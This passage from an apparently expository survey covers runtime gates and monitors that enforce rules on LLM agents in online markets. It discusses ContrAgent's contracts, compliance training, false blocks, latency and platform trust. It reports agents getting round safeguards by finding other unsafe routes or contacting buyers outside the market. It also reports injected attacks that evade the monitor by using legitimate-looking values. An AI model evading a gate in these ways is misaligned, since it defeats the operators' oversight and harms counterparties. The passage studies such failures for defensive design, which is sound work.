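Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the compliance score as half of the reward. The other half rewarded correct answers and closeness to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, the average compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13% to 57%. On 39 tasks with two patterns left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 8% to 46%. This suggests that the model learned something general about following procedures. However, it still failed every task in the hardest template, and they trained only one model.

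In these tests, single agents called tools that performed simple integer operations, with no market messages, counterparty or money involved. The results show how language models react to blocking and training in a controlled setting. An owner could train its agent on a market's published rules in the same way, which would probably lower the agent's violation rate, but the platform would still need a gate for rules that must never be broken.

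### Contracts for agents and their environment

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because someone else did not do their part. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that handles this by splitting each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee by the agent. In a market, the assumption could be that the buyer does not change the delivery address after paying, and the guarantee could be that the seller ships to the address on the order. If the buyer changes the address after paying, the assumption is permanently false, and the monitor does not count a misdirected parcel as a violation by the seller.

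ContrAgent rejects a message only if it makes an assumption or guarantee permanently false. Requirements that something eventually happen stay pending until the session ends, when the program reminds the agent of them and counts any that remain unmet as violations. AgentLTL also postpones such rules, but ContrAgent reports which side failed instead of a weighted score. Unlike *ProbGuard*, ContrAgent needs no earlier traces of the agent.

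Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including an online market. The service's rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. The table gives the share of permitted tasks completed and the share of forbidden tasks correctly refused.

| Method | Online market: completed / refused | All domains: completed / refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | 100% / 20% | 91% / 32% | – |
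| rules in the agent's instructions | 92% / 90% | 64% / 94% | 0.9 s |
| a second language model judges each call | 15% / 98% | 24% / 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 100% / 100% | 90% / 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, correct refusals fell to 45% when the rules were only in the instructions, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. This supports the claim that a gate's protection does not depend on what the agent has learned. However, the test favoured ContrAgent, because the benchmark supplies its rules in a structured form that translates directly into contracts. The terms of a real market usually do not translate so directly. Two of the three authors also belong to Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

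The system did less well against attacks hidden in text that agents read. In a replay of recorded attacks on 22 models, it reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call, for example because the attack only changed the agent's written answer. In the others, the harmful call used values that looked legitimate.

### The cost of false alarms

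When a check blocks whatever it flags, a false alarm stops a lawful trade, whereas in a report it wastes a reader's time. Even a low error rate per message can make at least one false block likely in a long negotiation.

Rules about typed fields need not cause any false blocks, but rules that require judging prose do. If a judge's information is fixed, reducing missed violations eventually increases false blocks. Ray tested this with 23 language-model judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 instructions with attackers' goals. With a target of missing at most 5% of the attacks, the calibration required every judge to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration used only half the attacks, and 17 or 18 examples cannot support a limit below 1/19, or about 5.3%. With a target of 10%, the judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked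 78% of the ordinary instructions.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next. If the gate blocks a seller's early award, the seller may wait for the right time or contact the buyer outside the market. Ray proves that operators cannot, in general, predict which will happen from records of runs without a gate, so they have to test the gate in operation. In one such test, with 949 runs per setting, a gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking can create new failures, but some could be due to chance if the agent's behavior varies between runs.

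The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports a more extreme case from a study of customer-service agents. The safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax and notes that the finding comes from a single study.

An operator should therefore reserve blocking for rules whose violation does serious harm. In another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, at least 97% of Claude 3.7's successful customer-service runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A gate that enforced every written rule would have interrupted nearly all of these runs for breaking a minor rule.

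Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking in the middle of a transaction can itself do damage. If C has paid into escrow and the gate then rejects A's delivery because of a badly formatted field, C has neither the money nor the goods. The gate should return the message for correction, and refund C if no valid one arrives in time.

### Delay and control of the gate

Every message has to wait for the gate's decision. ContrAgent's check took about 0.16 milliseconds per call in the replayed attacks. *ProbGuard* took 430 milliseconds to compute a probability, but less than 50 when it had calculated the values for all states in advance. In a sealed-bid auction, the platform can timestamp bids on arrival, before the check, so a slow check cannot make a bid late. In a market where the first acceptance wins, even a short delay can change the winner if it is longer for some buyers than for others.

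An owner can put a gate around its own agent, but other traders then have to trust the owner not to switch it off. A gate on the platform covers every agent, including those whose owners would not install one. It also lets the platform block a rival's bid and falsely claim that a rule required it. The platform could make this detectable by giving the sender a signed receipt for each message and naming the rule behind each block. The sender could then check the decision against the published rule, as long as the rule depends only on messages the sender can see.

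The platform should also log blocked messages. Suppose A tries to award an item too early in every auction, and the gate stops it each time. The delivered messages show no violations, so a buyer who sees only those would conclude that A follows the rule. If A then moves to a market without a gate, the log of blocked awards is a better guide to its behavior there than the delivered messages.
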